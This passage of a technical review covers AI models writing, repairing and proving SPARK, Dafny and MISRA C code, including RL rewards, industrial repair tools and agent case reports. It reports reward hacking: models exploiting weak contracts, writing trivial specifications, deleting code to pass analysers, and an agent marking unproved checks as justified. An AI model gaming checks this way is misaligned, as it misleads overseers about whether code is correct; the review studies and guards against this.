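Training on compilation also helps explain why Steelman built 11 of the ada-eval tasks but proved only 3. Compiler feedback cannot train a model to write useful loop invariants, because the compiler accepts almost any invariant with valid syntax and types. In `Double_Number`, it would accept both `Result >= Count` and `Result = 2 * Count`. Running the program would not distinguish them either, because both are true on every pass. Only a proof attempt shows that `Result >= Count` is too weak to establish the postcondition.

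After seeing the ada-eval results, the developer planned to add proof to the training loop. *Do you use Artificial Intelligence for Ada coding?* also describes a prototype that sends compiler errors to a second agent for repair, so the same compiler would be used both in training and as a filter. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* reports that Qwen3-Coder improved considerably with one explanation in the prompt, so training may not be the easiest way to improve SPARK results.

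### Reinforcement learning from proof results

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. No published study appears to have used GNATprove, Frama-C or a MISRA analyser as the checker. The closest evidence comes from Dafny, whose verifier works much like GNATprove.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Dafny tasks, with partial credit for programs that compiled but did not verify. The average score on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan read the model's answers to five of these tasks and found it was exploiting weak contracts. In one task, the contract required only that the result be non-negative, and the model returned 0. In another, the contract included a helper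 function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

Dafny's verdicts were correct in both cases because the programs met their contracts. A model rewarded for GNATprove's acceptance could exploit a weak SPARK contract in the same way, and the reward would then not encourage it to learn about loops.

Tan used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate tasks for weak or leaky contracts, and kept 1,149 of the 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark. Training on these was much harder, and the held-out score peaked at 0.247 before falling to 0.097 by the end. A larger model, with 30 billion parameters and up to four attempts using Dafny's messages, did better, verifying 5.4% of held-out tasks before training and 31.1% afterwards.

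The problem is worse when the model writes the specification. *Re:Form* (2025) rewarded a model for specifications that Dafny could verify against given code, and the model began writing specifications so weak that they were trivial to verify. *Re:Form* had to add a reward based on the logical relation between specifications.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, designed a reward to prevent such shortcuts. They fixed the contract and gave partial credit for each kind of proof obligation. If a task has ten obligations of one kind and a program leaves three unproved, it scores 0.7 for that kind. They count the obligations before the model starts, so adding easy ones, such as a loop invariant that is just `true`, doesn't raise the score. They then take a weighted average across the kinds, with postconditions weighted most when the model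 writes the code. An audit adjusts the resulting score.

| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| A complete proof with the contract unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| An honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| A program that verifies only because the model changed the contract | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A program that assumes what it should prove | −2 or lower |

A similar reward for SPARK would need to penalise unauthorised uses of `pragma Assume`, `pragma Annotate` and `SPARK_Mode => Off`.

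Training raised the share of held-out DafnyBench programs that the model could write and prove from 66.1% to 93.5%. Fine-tuning on finished reference proofs lowered it to 53.2%. Training with the same settings but a reward only for complete proofs reached 71.0%. When every attempt at a task fails, an all-or-nothing reward scores them all the same, so the model cannot learn which was best. Even a rough measure of progress, such as the number of unproved checks, can therefore help training.

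### Testing with a second checker

A model trained on one analyser's verdicts may learn the MISRA rules, or it may learn what that analyser fails to report. Undecidable rules offer the clearest opportunity for the second. In MISRA's example of the unset variable, an analyser may report nothing once the function passes the variable's address to another file. A model could then remove the message by setting the variable or by adding a pointless call that passes its address to another file. The call would earn the same reward but leave the defect in place.

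A second analyser with the same rules enabled could show whether the model has learned the rules or only how to satisfy the training analyser. Researchers would give the model the same new tasks before and after training, then score both sets of programs with both tools. If violations fall by 80% under the training analyser and 75% under the other, the model has probably learned the rules. If they fall by 80% and 20%, much of the improvement is specific to one tool. Researchers also need hidden functional tests, because both analysers could miss the same faults and would accept a function that breaks no rules but does nothing.

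Research on secure code shows that relying on a single analyser can be misleading. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) re-examined SafeCoder, one of CertiCoder's baselines. The analyser CodeQL rated 54.6% of its output secure, but only 10.2% passed both the functional tests and several analysers. Any model would score lower on this much stricter standard, so the drop does not prove that SafeCoder was overfitted to CodeQL. But the study also found that analysers disproportionately rated broken code as secure, which explains part of the drop. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which a security method produced code containing only an import and a function declaration.

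Analysers also miss many real defects. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, 62% to 87% of working programs failed at least one security test, while the analysers flagged only about 5%. A model's code could pass every check in such an analyser and remain almost as insecure as before. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) added a benchmark that uses a second analyser, SonarQube, to check that its results did not depend on CodeQL alone.

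CertiCoder's F1 and J1 scores cover functional correctness on separate test problems, which guards against empty but compliant programs. Its abstract mentions no second analyser. For Steelman, GNATprove was an unplanned second check, and it showed that far more of the code compiled than could be proved.

Ma and colleagues ran the strongest test of this kind. They had the language model fix real issues in Python projects while proving a model of the required behaviour, then ran each project's tests, which they had withheld. Training raised the share of issues resolved from 59.6% to 72.5%, so it improved more than just the verifier's score. The trained models also did better on Rust programs checked by Verus, though this training had used neither Rust nor Verus. Some of the skill therefore transfers, but Verus checked new programs rather than rechecking those Dafny had accepted.

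## Industrial reports of models repairing MISRA violations

Companies that need MISRA compliance usually already have a lot of C code, so many want a model to repair it more than to write new code. The existing code mostly works, so a repair has to remove the violation without changing what the program does or adding a new violation. Since 2024, several companies have described tools for this, but few report how many of the repairs were correct.

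### Whether to repair at all

Some violations are better left alone. MISRA Rule 17.7 requires a program to use the value that a function returns. NVIDIA engineers found thousands of breaches of it when they ran the analyser Coverity on the Linux kernel. Gurvitz, Singha and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Violation Tsunami*, give examples that need quite different treatment:

- One function reads a hardware error register only because reading it clears the register. The value has no use there, so the right response is a deviation.
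- The kernel ignores the result of its message-printing function in 7,917 places. This is harmless unless a safety function depends on the printing, so NVIDIA covers them all with a single permit, a deviation agreed in advance for a recurring case.
- `memcpy_sglist`, which copies data for the kernel's encryption code, ignored the result of a step that can fail. After a failure it copied nothing, and the kernel could leak uninitialised memory to ordinary programs. Nobody had known of this security hole.

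Casting each result to `void` would typically silence the analyser in all these places without fixing the leak. Someone has to work out what each call is for to choose the right fix. Coverity reported 2.65 million MISRA violations in 2.35 million lines, far too many to examine by hand, so NVIDIA has a model sort them before anyone edits the code. The model labels a violation as harmless only if it finds proof in the code. Sorting 584 possible reads of unset variables took 31 minutes. Gurvitz and colleagues do not report how often the labels are right. This matters because wrongly labelling a violation as harmless hides a real fault behind a deviation.

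### The steps of a repair pipeline

The most detailed public description of a pipeline comes from the software company Critical Software, which presented a prototype at a European Space Agency (ESA) conference. Fonseca, Nunes and Silva (2025), in *Automated AI-Driven Code Repair*, describe roughly these steps:

1. **Analysis.** The analyser SonarQube scans the code and lists each violation with its rule, file and line.
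2. **Context.** A script groups the violations by type and collects the code around each one. It sends the whole file if that has at most 300 lines, and otherwise the enclosing function. If there is no enclosing function, it sends ten lines on either side.
3. **Patch.** The model returns only the necessary changes. The script applies them and keeps track of how each one shifts the line numbers of the rest.
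4. **Build and test.** A server rebuilds the program and runs its tests, and the script reverts any fix that fails.
5. **Report.** The tool lists the old violations that remain and any new ones, and logs every prompt and explanation for reviewers.

The context step limits what the model can repair safely. A single function is enough context for adding braces, but changing a parameter's type can affect every caller, and some callers may be in other files. Fonseca and colleagues found that some fixes needed more of the program than would fit in the prompt.

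They tried the prototype on two C projects from the space industry.

| SonarQube's count | Spacecraft platform, about 170,000 lines | Experiment module, about 28,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | 33 → 8 | 18 → 5 |
| Maintainability findings | 243 → 153 | 425 → 107 |
| Security hotspots | 49 → 31 | 275 → 15 |
| Test coverage | 96.0% → 86.5% | 74.1% → 74.6% |

These are SonarQube's own categories, so they don't show how many violations of required MISRA rules remain. On the larger project, the share of code that the tests don't run rose from 4% to 13.5%, which is a warning sign. The repairs may have added branches, such as error checks, that the existing tests never reach, or removed code that the tests did reach. If they added branches, someone has to write more tests.

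Fonseca and colleagues also report that some models seemed to outperform GPT-4o mini but had "simply removed the code", and that a fix can pass the tests and still change the program's behaviour. They describe the tool as an exploratory prototype that the company does not use in production.

### Woven by Toyota's 80%

The best-known industrial result comes from Woven by Toyota, the carmaker's software company. *Agentic AI for a Zero-Accident Future* (Koide, Mochimaru and Sawai, November 2025) presents MISRA Copilot, a tool Woven built with Microsoft. It uses three model-based agents and a database of earlier fixes by Woven and Toyota. The Coder proposes a fix, the Reviewer criticises its structure and readability, and the Evaluator judges whether it complies with MISRA and gives a reason and a confidence score. The tool then opens a pull request, which an engineer accepts or rejects.

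In a proof of concept on Woven's own driver-assistance code, the tool automatically resolved 81.5% of violations, and 97.1% of the code it generated was syntactically correct, though syntactically correct code can still fail to compile.

Koide and colleagues omit most of the information needed to interpret the 81.5% figure. They do not give the size of the code, the MISRA edition, the rules involved or the analyser. They also do not report any tests of the repaired code, a count of new violations, or how many pull requests the engineers accepted. They do not make clear whether an analyser or the Evaluator, itself a model, decided that a violation was resolved.

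They also don't describe the remaining 18.5% of violations. If those are the hard ones, such as pointer faults that span several files, they could make up far more than a fifth of the repair work.

Microsoft's *Woven by Toyota and Azure OpenAI Service automate 80% of software code* (2025) quotes a Woven engineer who says the company corrected about 60,000 errors in one recognition module. If the tool proposed fixes for 81.5% of them, engineers would have about 49,000 proposals to check and 11,000 errors to handle themselves. Checking the proposals at two minutes each would take about 1,600 hours, although engineers could save time by approving similar fixes together.

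Koide and colleagues call the savings of several hundred million yen (several million dollars) "early projections" and do not show the calculation. Woven was still evaluating the tool for possible deployment when they published the figure.

The two accounts also differ on what produced the improvement. Koide and colleagues start from a success rate of about 50% with a general-purpose model and present the database and the three agents as the way to raise it. But Microsoft says the rate rose to about 80% in January 2025, when Woven replaced GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1, and that it proposed the three-agent design afterwards. If the tests used comparable code, the better model accounts for nearly all the gain, and the agents mainly supply explanations for reviewers. Both companies benefit from a good result, since Woven is promoting its own tool and Microsoft sells the service that runs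 it.

### The European Space Agency project

An ESA-funded project had lower scores but much more informative results. ESA's *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Code Repair After Code Static Analysis Verification* (2024) describes how Thales Alenia Space España and the University of Alcalá trained models to repair on-board C code. Their data included MISRA violations paired with human developers' corrections. Some of these came from instrument and boot software for CO2M, a mission in Europe's Copernicus programme (ESA, 2024).

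| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThalesGPT, a modified GPT-3.5 | 4.5% | not given | not given |
| Code Llama, fine-tuned | 17.4% | 22.6% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3, with more training data | 40% | not given | 18.1% |

The first version of the tool, based on Code Llama, produced two wrong repairs for every correct one. A developer using it might have spent more time rejecting bad suggestions than the good ones saved. The version based on Llama 3 produced a little over two correct repairs for each wrong one. The team changed the model and the training data together, so it is unclear from the results which change helped more.

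Repair rates also differ widely between rules, which averages don't show. Code Llama fixed every violation of some MISRA rules but often failed on others, such as those on the misuse of parameters, because it misinterpreted the context. A project could use such results to enable the tool only for the rules it handles well.

The summary doesn't give the number of violations tested or how the team judged a repair correct, and it claims that productivity "improved significantly" without a measurement. Still, it shows how many repairs were wrong, which Woven's account does not. The 40% and the 81.5% are not comparable, because ESA's figure counts correct repairs and Woven's counts resolved violations, on different code and with much newer models. The finished tool runs whenever a developer submits code and lists suggested fixes for the developer to consider.

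### Analysers that a model can call

In these pipelines, a script runs the analyser and passes the results to the model. Vendors now also let the model run the analyser itself. AdaCore's *Sneak preview of the CodeSonar MCP server analyzing C code* (May 2026) demonstrated this for MISRA violations. An MCP server gives a model a standard way to use outside software. CodeSonar's server lets an agent start an analysis and check whether it has finished, so the agent can edit the code and analyse it again.

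The demonstration is evidence that the product exists, but AdaCore published no success rate with it, and a vendor can choose which example to show. In a second video, *Static analysis, compiler and code coverage driven by an LLM* (Hermeling, 2026), AdaCore's head of technical marketing added a compiler and a coverage tool. An agent with a coverage tool could at least detect a drop in coverage like the one in Critical Software's project.

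Several competitors offer much the same loop. Parasoft provides instructions for agents to fix violations one rule at a time and verify the fixes after each iteration, and MathWorks' *Turning AI Coding Agents into Trusted Verification Engineers with Polyspace Agentic Toolkit* describes a similar cycle. The analyser vendor BUGSENG does give a number. Its *ECLAIR AI Companion* (2026) reports about three times the output for the same effort in repeated internal experiments, which covered drafting deviations as well as fixing code. The company does not say how many engineers or tasks were involved or how it measured output, and it sells the tested version of the tool as a paid add-on.

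### Controlled tests on other findings in C

Academic studies of other analysers give a better idea of what a model can do with a warning. *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024) used Infer, Meta's analyser for memory errors and similar faults. Four open models wrote small C programs, in which Infer reported 44 faults. Each model then had up to six rounds to remove all 44, including those in the other models' code.

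The two best models each removed 39 of the 44 reported faults (89%). The average was about 77%, but this leaves out six faults that Infer could not recheck because one model's repairs no longer compiled. Infer still reported a total of 39 faults across the four models' repairs. The researchers inspected these by hand and judged only one to be real. Only 5 of the original 44 were false alarms, so these could account for at most 20 of the remaining reports across the four models. Many of the others must have been real faults that a model had fixed in a way Infer did not recognise. An analyser's count can therefore understate a model's success as well as overstate it.

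The same models did worse at repairing wrong behaviour. The best one fixed 59% of 155 incorrect programs when given a failing test. They were also very poor at finding the memory faults without Infer's report. Umer's chatbots similarly overlooked many of their own MISRA violations when prompted to correct their code. Dolcetti and colleagues suggest that the models do better when the objective is clear and they don't need to understand the whole problem. Their models were small and date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones should do considerably better on both tasks.

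In *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026) tested models on 5,000 C tasks. They gave the models compiler messages, warnings from the analyser CodeQL, results from a tool that explores execution paths, and examples of earlier repairs. CodeLlama 7B's CodeQL errors fell by 84%, from 15,088 to 2,463. The security defect rate fell less, from 49% to 19%.

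Neither study shows how many repairs a careful reviewer would accept, but a study of Java, *CodeCureAgent* (2025), does. It tested an agent on 1,000 SonarQube warnings and accepted an edit only if the project built, the warning disappeared, no new warning arose and all tests passed. The agent produced such an edit for 96.8% of the warnings, but the rate of correct fixes was 86.3%, so roughly one accepted edit in ten was wrong despite passing every automatic check. Woven reports no comparable set of checks, so the share of wrong repairs within its 81.5% could be larger.

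A second checker is as useful for testing repairs as for testing trained models. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, guidance from an analyser significantly raised the share of working Python programs with no warnings in all 12 comparisons, but independent security tests confirmed a significant gain in only 2.

### Repair by fixed rules

Some violations need no language model. Svoboda, Flynn and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Code Repair for C/C++ Static Analysis Alerts*, built a tool at Carnegie Mellon University that edits code by fixed algorithms. It targets three guidelines in CERT C, a coding standard concerned mainly with security:

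- If a pointer might be null, the tool wraps it in a check that calls error-handling code.
- If a program might read a variable before setting it, the tool sets the variable to zero where the program declares it.
- If a program stores a result and never uses it, the tool removes the assignment but keeps the function call.

Svoboda and colleagues chose repairs that should be harmless even when the warning is a false alarm. They excluded memory leaks because the usual repair is to add a call to `free()`, which may make the program free the same memory twice if the leak is not real.

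The tool repaired 8,718 of 9,234 warnings (94%) in the source code of git, the version-control program. Git's own tests gave the same results before and after the repairs, with no clear change in running time. More than 99% of the repairs set a variable to zero, so the 94% mostly reflects one very simple edit. The researchers approved only 3 of 10 sampled repairs for unused results, and they left that type of repair off by default.

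Even a predictable edit can be wrong for a particular program. By default, the null check aborts the program, though users can substitute their own error handling. Aborting is reasonable for git but could be dangerous in a brake controller. Zero can also be a bad starting value if it could be mistaken for a real sensor reading.

A fixed rule makes the same edit every time, so engineers can review the rule once instead of thousands of separate patches. This works well for missing braces but much less well for `memcpy_sglist`, where the repair depends on what the function should do after a failure. No published study appears to have compared a model with fixed rules on the same MISRA violations, and the ESA team put template-based repair outside its project's scope. In Java, *CodeCureAgent* outperformed Sorald, which uses repair templates.

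*Source-to-Source Approach for MISRA-C* introduces a rule-based tool for MISRA C:2012 itself, the Clava-MISRA library. It corrects the violations it can and lists the rest with reasons. If a function lacks a return statement, the user can specify a default value for the tool to insert, according to the SPeCS documentation. A language model would normally choose the value itself and might get it wrong.

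## Case reports of agents writing and proving SPARK systems

In 2026, some engineers have given agents a much broader job than repairing warnings. They ask an agent to write a cryptographic library, a network protocol or a rover's navigation in SPARK, and to keep going until GNATprove accepts it. The published accounts are case reports by the people who supervised the agents. The programs are far larger than the SPARK benchmark tasks, and the reports explain in detail where the agents got stuck. But they mostly describe one attempt at each program, so they can't give a success rate.

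### Philipp's security software

The largest example is the collection of security software that Philipp described in July 2026. Its 77,700 lines of Ada and SPARK include encryption, hashing, digital signatures and several network protocols, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 proof obligations. A chat client combines many of the parts and runs on a small kernel that isolates programs from one another, without an ordinary operating system.

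Philipp began with GPT-5.5 and later switched to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to reduce costs. Quality did not noticeably change, although Philipp reports no side-by-side test of the two models. Each ran as an agent in its developer's command-line tool. Starting from a published standard or an English description, the agent worked through these steps:

1. Write tests that can run automatically.
2. Write the package specification, with contracts and with types restricted to narrow ranges.
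3. Write the code, along with its loop invariants, assertions and ghost code.
4. Compile the program and run the tests.
5. Run GNATprove and deal with whatever it could not prove.

For the last step, the agent first decides why a check is unproved. It considers bugs, weak annotations, the provers' limits and missing frame conditions, which state what a loop or subprogram leaves unchanged. It then tries easy repairs, such as a tighter type or a more exact precondition, before giving the provers more time. Unlike GPT-4o in the Marmaragan test, the agent could also rewrite the code, which matters because some correct code is very hard to prove as first written.

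GNATprove was the strongest of four automatic checks. Known-answer tests compared the program's output with examples published by standards bodies. Interoperability tests connected the program to independent software such as OpenSSL and OpenSSH. Timing tests checked for operations whose duration depends on secret data, because an attacker who can measure that duration may work out a key. Philipp had to build the timing tests into a pass-or-fail check because proofs of what a program computes don't cover how long it takes.

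The weaker checks were necessary. The agent's code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, passed every proof even though two fields were in the wrong order. The error appeared only when the program exchanged encrypted data with OpenSSH.

The human supervisor wrote no code, contracts or proof steps, but chose among the agent's proposals, set the direction of the architecture, watched for specification gaming and decided when the tools' feedback had stopped being useful. Those decisions require an understanding of both SPARK and the standards, so the result is not evidence of what an agent could do for a novice.

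### What the 49,280 obligations establish

GNATprove proved that some parts of the collection compute the right function, but for most parts it proved only the absence of run-time errors, which is SPARK's Silver level.

| Part of the collection | What GNATprove proved | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2 and SHA-3 hashes | Right function | Known-answer tests |
| AES encryption | Right function | Known-answer and timing tests |
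| X25519 key exchange | Right function | Known-answer and timing tests |
| Ed25519 signatures | No run-time errors | Known-answer and timing tests |
| ML-KEM and FrodoKEM (post-quantum key exchange) | No run-time errors | Known-answer and timing tests |
| ML-DSA, XMSS and LMS (post-quantum signatures) | No run-time errors; for LMS, also that a new key's first signature verifies | Known-answer tests; reference programs for XMSS and LMS |
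| TLS 1.3 and Matrix chat client | No run-time errors | Published examples; OpenSSL and matrix.org |
| IKEv2, for private networks | No run-time errors | strongSwan |
| SSH | No run-time errors | OpenSSH |
| Post-quantum certificate authority | Right function for parsing; no run-time errors in the code that handles signatures | Unit tests; use through TLS |
| Hash map, written by a person | Right function | Unit tests |

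"Right function" means that the code matches a ghost model, a mathematical description that exists only for the proof. X25519, for example, calculates with whole numbers modulo 2<sup>255</sup> − 19. These are too large for a machine word, so a program must split each one across several words and carry between them. The ghost model describes the same arithmetic without the splitting and carrying. GNATprove proved that the code agrees with the model, and therefore that the full sequence of operations computes the multiplication X25519 requires.

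The post-quantum schemes, designed to resist quantum computers, have no such model. A Silver proof of ML-KEM would still succeed if the program always returned the wrong key. The evidence that it returns the right one comes from tests on particular inputs. Philipp explains that functional proofs were feasible only where the mathematics was simple enough to model. None of the protocol programs has a proof that it follows its protocol, or that the protocol keeps data secret.

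*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at Google DeepMind that have since proved similar security properties, such as forward secrecy, for the library behind the Signal messaging app. The proofs apply to the library's machine code and run to about 6.5 million lines of Lean.

The total of 49,280 obligations includes 5,039 from the hash map, a structure for looking up values by key, and a person wrote that code and its contracts. Excluding its 1,800 lines leaves about 75,900 lines and 44,241 obligations for code that agents wrote. The total is also a poor measure of how much of the program has been shown to be correct, because a large total may reflect an ambitious contract or a lot of array indexing. The hash map has nearly three obligations per line, while the SSH program has about one for every three lines.

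But the hash map is better evidence in one respect, because a person supplied the contract and the agent could not weaken it to make the proof easier. For the rest of the collection, the agent wrote the specification and a human reviewed it against the standard.

The automatic provers could not prove two obligations, a fact about byte positions in ML-KEM and an identity about transposing an 8-by-8 grid of bits in AES. Philipp therefore moved the agent to Isabelle/HOL, an interactive prover in which the user supplies the steps of the argument and a small trusted program checks each one. The agent wrote both proofs. Nobody had to add an unproved mathematical axiom anywhere in the collection.

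Proved code can still be hard to maintain. The agent copied the FrodoKEM logic for each parameter set instead of using Ada's generics, which are designed to avoid such duplication, and some comments did not match the code.

### Why a drone service would not prove

Most of the other detailed reports come from AdaCore, which sells SPARK Pro. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* promotes GNAT Foundry, a product that combines AI code generation with SPARK proof. AdaCore has an interest in showing that the combination works, but its reports are still useful because they describe failures at length.

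AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (April 2026) reports a failure. Tony Aiello, a product manager at AdaCore, asked an agent to translate part of OpenUxAS, a US Air Force research platform for cooperating drones, from C++ into SPARK. He chose the service that manages the drones' sensors.

The translation itself went well. The agent built a test system that sends the same messages to the C++ and SPARK versions and compares their answers. It then wrote requirements for the service, tests that covered 98% of the C++, and about a thousand lines of SPARK. The agent read the C++ while writing the tests, so they are not an independent check on it. After the agent fixed a few bugs, the SPARK version behaved like the C++ one.

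Then Aiello asked for a Silver proof. The agent proved very little and marked the failed checks as justified. Aiello spent the next couple of weeks, part-time, proving most of the service, and gives five reasons why the agent failed.

The code was badly structured for proof, with more than ten levels of nesting at its core, including five nested loops. When GNATprove sends an obligation to the provers, it also sends the facts that hold at that point in the program, called the proof context. Deeply nested code accumulates many facts, most of them irrelevant to any one check, and the provers may run out of time working through them. *Managing the Proof Context in SPARK* (2026), a workshop talk about how SPARK limits this context, describes controlling its size as key to proving larger programs.

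Aiello had the agent split the code into small subprograms. This helps most with loops whose passes are independent of one another, as in this sketch:

```ada
for I in Readings'Range loop
   Convert_And_Clamp (Readings (I));
end loop;
```

If the conversion is written out inside the loop, GNATprove has to handle it within an induction over all the passes. Moving it to a separate subprogram lets GNATprove prove it once, for any reading, and the loop then relies on the subprogram's contract. Each new subprogram needs a contract, but Aiello considers this mostly a fair trade-off, since the same facts would otherwise have to appear as assertions.

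The agent had also copied its numeric types from C++. A 32-bit integer in C++ became a 32-bit integer in SPARK, with no indication of what values it could hold. The following invented example shows why this matters:

```ada
Total := Distance + Margin;        --  both Int32: may overflow

subtype Metres is Int32 range 0 .. 20_000;
Total := Distance + Margin;        --  both Metres: at most 40_000
```

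The first addition is impossible to prove safe if nothing else limits the two numbers, because each could be over two billion. With the narrower type and an `Int32` total, the proof is trivial. The programmer needs to know that no distance in this system exceeds 20 kilometres, but doesn't need a cleverer invariant. In a well-run project, a document about the system's inputs states that limit. Here the agent had to reconstruct it from the requirements, the message formats and the C++. Aiello says changing the types made the proof possible where it had been impossible.

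Floating-point arithmetic remained difficult even with good types. To get proofs at GNATprove's level 2, Aiello had to state the range of most intermediate results. Level 3 needed fewer of these statements because it allows the provers more time.

Trigonometry was a special case because SPARK's contract for the sine function guarantees only that the result lies between −1 and 1. If a program divides by the sine of an angle that is always between 30 and 90 degrees, the sine is at least 0.5, but GNATprove still reports a possible division by zero. Aiello added an axiom, a ghost subprogram without a body whose contract gives the tighter range. GNATprove accepts the contract without proof, so Aiello considers an axiom nearly as risky as `pragma Assume`. The agent did not suggest using an axiom at first, but later proposed a correct one of its own.

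The C++ code had a bug. When a sensor was not pointing at the ground, the code could calculate that it covered an area of nearly infinite or even negative width. The agent copied this bug into the SPARK version. A test comparing the two versions would pass with the bug in both and fail if the agent corrected it. The failed proof indicated a problem, but a person had to suspect a bug before the agent could help diagnose it. Aiello then set sensible limits in the SPARK version and marked the affected tests as expected to differ.

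Results on easier code had been much better. AdaCore's *Migrating C to Ada SPARK with Agentic AI* (2026), published two weeks earlier, describes moving parts of curl, a widely used data transfer program, from C to SPARK one file at a time. It suggests starting with self-contained calculations such as base64 encoding. It lists nine units as proved to Silver, although its diagram shows one of them, a buffer queue, as still awaiting proof. Much of the rest of curl allocates memory or calls functions through pointers, and AdaCore says that code needs a redesign first.

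One of the curl proofs shows that a small change to the code can be more useful than an annotation. Before adding data to a buffer, a program has to check that there is room. The obvious test, `Pos + Len > Max`, can overflow if `Len` is very large. The proved version first rejects any `Len` greater than `Max`, then tests `Pos > Max - Len`. Neither step can overflow, so the provers need no extra annotation for this check.

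### A rover's position, proved to Silver

By July, Aiello had used an agent to prove code with much harder arithmetic. AdaCore's *MARS Rover GNC* (2026) describes a simulated rover that estimates its position from its wheels, a gyroscope and a simulated GPS. It uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements. The procedure `Predict` moves the estimate forward every 40 milliseconds, and `Update` corrects it whenever a GPS reading arrives, about twice a second.

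The filter multiplies floating-point numbers throughout, and the provers could not bound the products inside `Predict`. The agent's solution was to move each difficult piece of arithmetic into a lemma, a ghost procedure that exists to establish one fact. It wrote about ten. They would have looked something like this:

```ada
procedure Lemma_Product (A, B : Float) with
  Ghost,
  Pre  => A in -10.0 .. 10.0 and then B in -2.0 .. 2.0,
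  Post => A * B in -20.0 .. 20.0;

procedure Lemma_Product (A, B : Float) is null;
```

The lemma's body is empty because it does nothing at run time. The provers can prove its postcondition from the two ranges alone, without considering the rest of the filter. `Predict` then calls the lemma and uses its postcondition. With these lemmas, GNATprove proved the whole estimator at level 2.

AdaCore describes this as automatic and autonomous, which is a bit generous. Aiello had first told the agent to replace its raw numeric types with narrow ones. When the agent proposed going back to plain `Float` for the rover's position, Aiello explained why this would only move the problem to larger numbers. The agent found the restructuring and the lemmas after that conversation. It eventually went back to `Float`, which was acceptable for Silver. Still, the agent worked out which ten facts to isolate without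 being told how, and that takes skill.

### The Gold proof that failed

The Silver proof shows that `Predict` and `Update` are free of run-time errors as long as their preconditions hold, meaning that their inputs stay within certain large but sensible limits. The rover's control loop has to guarantee this at every call. Since the loop feeds each result back in as the next input, the inputs have to stay within those limits indefinitely.

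The contract for `Predict` cannot guarantee that its result always satisfies its own precondition. Nothing in the estimator prevents the rover from driving in one direction forever, and errors build up until `Update` corrects them with a GPS reading.

What the proof needed was a smaller region inside the limits, from which 13 predictions in a row are safe. (AdaCore counts 13 calls to `Predict` for each GPS reading.) With invented numbers, suppose that both procedures accept a value of up to 100, and that each call to `Predict` raises it by at most 2. The argument then goes as follows:

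1. Initialisation sets the value to 74 or less.
2. Thirteen calls to `Predict` add at most 26, so the value never exceeds 100 and every call meets its precondition.
3. `Update` takes any value up to 100 and brings it back to 74 or less.
4. The rover is back where it was after step 1, so the cycle can repeat forever.

This is induction, as in a loop invariant, but over a cycle of 14 calls. The agent and Aiello could state the property but could not prove it for the real filter, which has four estimated quantities and a matrix describing their uncertainty.

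Some of the versions they tried were false. Aiello refuted a crucial lemma with GNATfuzz, a tool that searches for inputs that make a program fail. For other versions, the provers could prove only a very loose limit on how much one step changes the estimate. In the example, if the provers could prove only that `Predict` adds at most 10, the proof would have to allow for thirteen calls adding 130, and step 2 would fail even though the true increase is never more than 2.

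Aiello settled for weaker contracts. Two postconditions remained unproved, so the program checks them as it runs. The control loop also checks the preconditions before each call, and if one fails, the rover shuts down its navigation and returns to its earlier mode of operation. The agent then proved the control loop to Silver almost on the first attempt. The proof shows that no run-time errors can occur other than these deliberate exceptions, but it doesn't rule those out.

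AdaCore concludes that agents can derive and formalise extremely complex Gold properties, but the evidence for this is weak because some of the properties were false and the rest were unproved. The failure is not strong evidence against agents either, since a human expert might well have failed in the same place. Aiello thinks a Kalman filter is a poor fit for SPARK and that a proof on paper would have been more suitable.

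### A memory server with C and Rust underneath

In August, Aiello reported a faster success in AdaCore's *memcp* (2026). The personal project was a server that stores an AI agent's past sessions so that later sessions can look things up. Aiello had a working Python version and asked an agent to translate it into SPARK. The agent wrote all the code and Aiello reviewed it. Just over a week later, almost everything except the calls to three outside libraries was in SPARK and proved to Silver level, with no `pragma Assume` and no failed checks marked as justified.

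Aiello credits the models for the apparent rapid progress since April, but the tasks were also very different. The memory server mostly handles text, which needs little of the geometry and floating-point arithmetic that the agent failed on in the drone service. By August the agent also had instructions based on the earlier failures.

The difficulties were at the boundary with the outside libraries, which are written in C and Rust. GNATprove cannot read them, so it believes whatever the SPARK declarations state about them. The agent's declarations left things out. One of the library functions returns the number of database rows that the last operation changed. In simplified form, the agent's version had this consequence:

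```ada
function Changes (Db : Connection) return Integer
  with Import;                         --  the body is in C

Before := Changes (Db);
Insert_Row (Db);                       --  also in C
After  := Changes (Db);
pragma Assert (Before = After);        --  provable, but false
```

SPARK normally assumes that a function always returns the same output for the same input. These declarations omit the fact that the database exists outside the program and can change. GNATprove therefore concludes that the two results are equal, and might "prove" later checks from this false conclusion. Aiello corrected this by declaring the database as external state, specifying which subprograms read or modify it, and marking `Changes` as a function whose result may vary.

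Aiello also had to explain to the agent that SPARK can track ownership of an outside resource such as a database connection. If the programmer marks a type as needing release, GNATprove reports any path on which the program fails to release an object of that type. After this explanation, the Silver proof also ruled out leaks of database connections and two other kinds of resource.

In both cases the agent had produced code that worked and mostly proved, but it did not understand that, at a boundary like this, the contract is the only information GNATprove has. No proof could supply the missing facts, so Aiello checked the C code by reading and testing it. Testing was also needed to check whether the new server gave the same answers as the Python version, because Aiello had trouble thinking of useful Gold properties for it.

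### Cryptography from an outside specification

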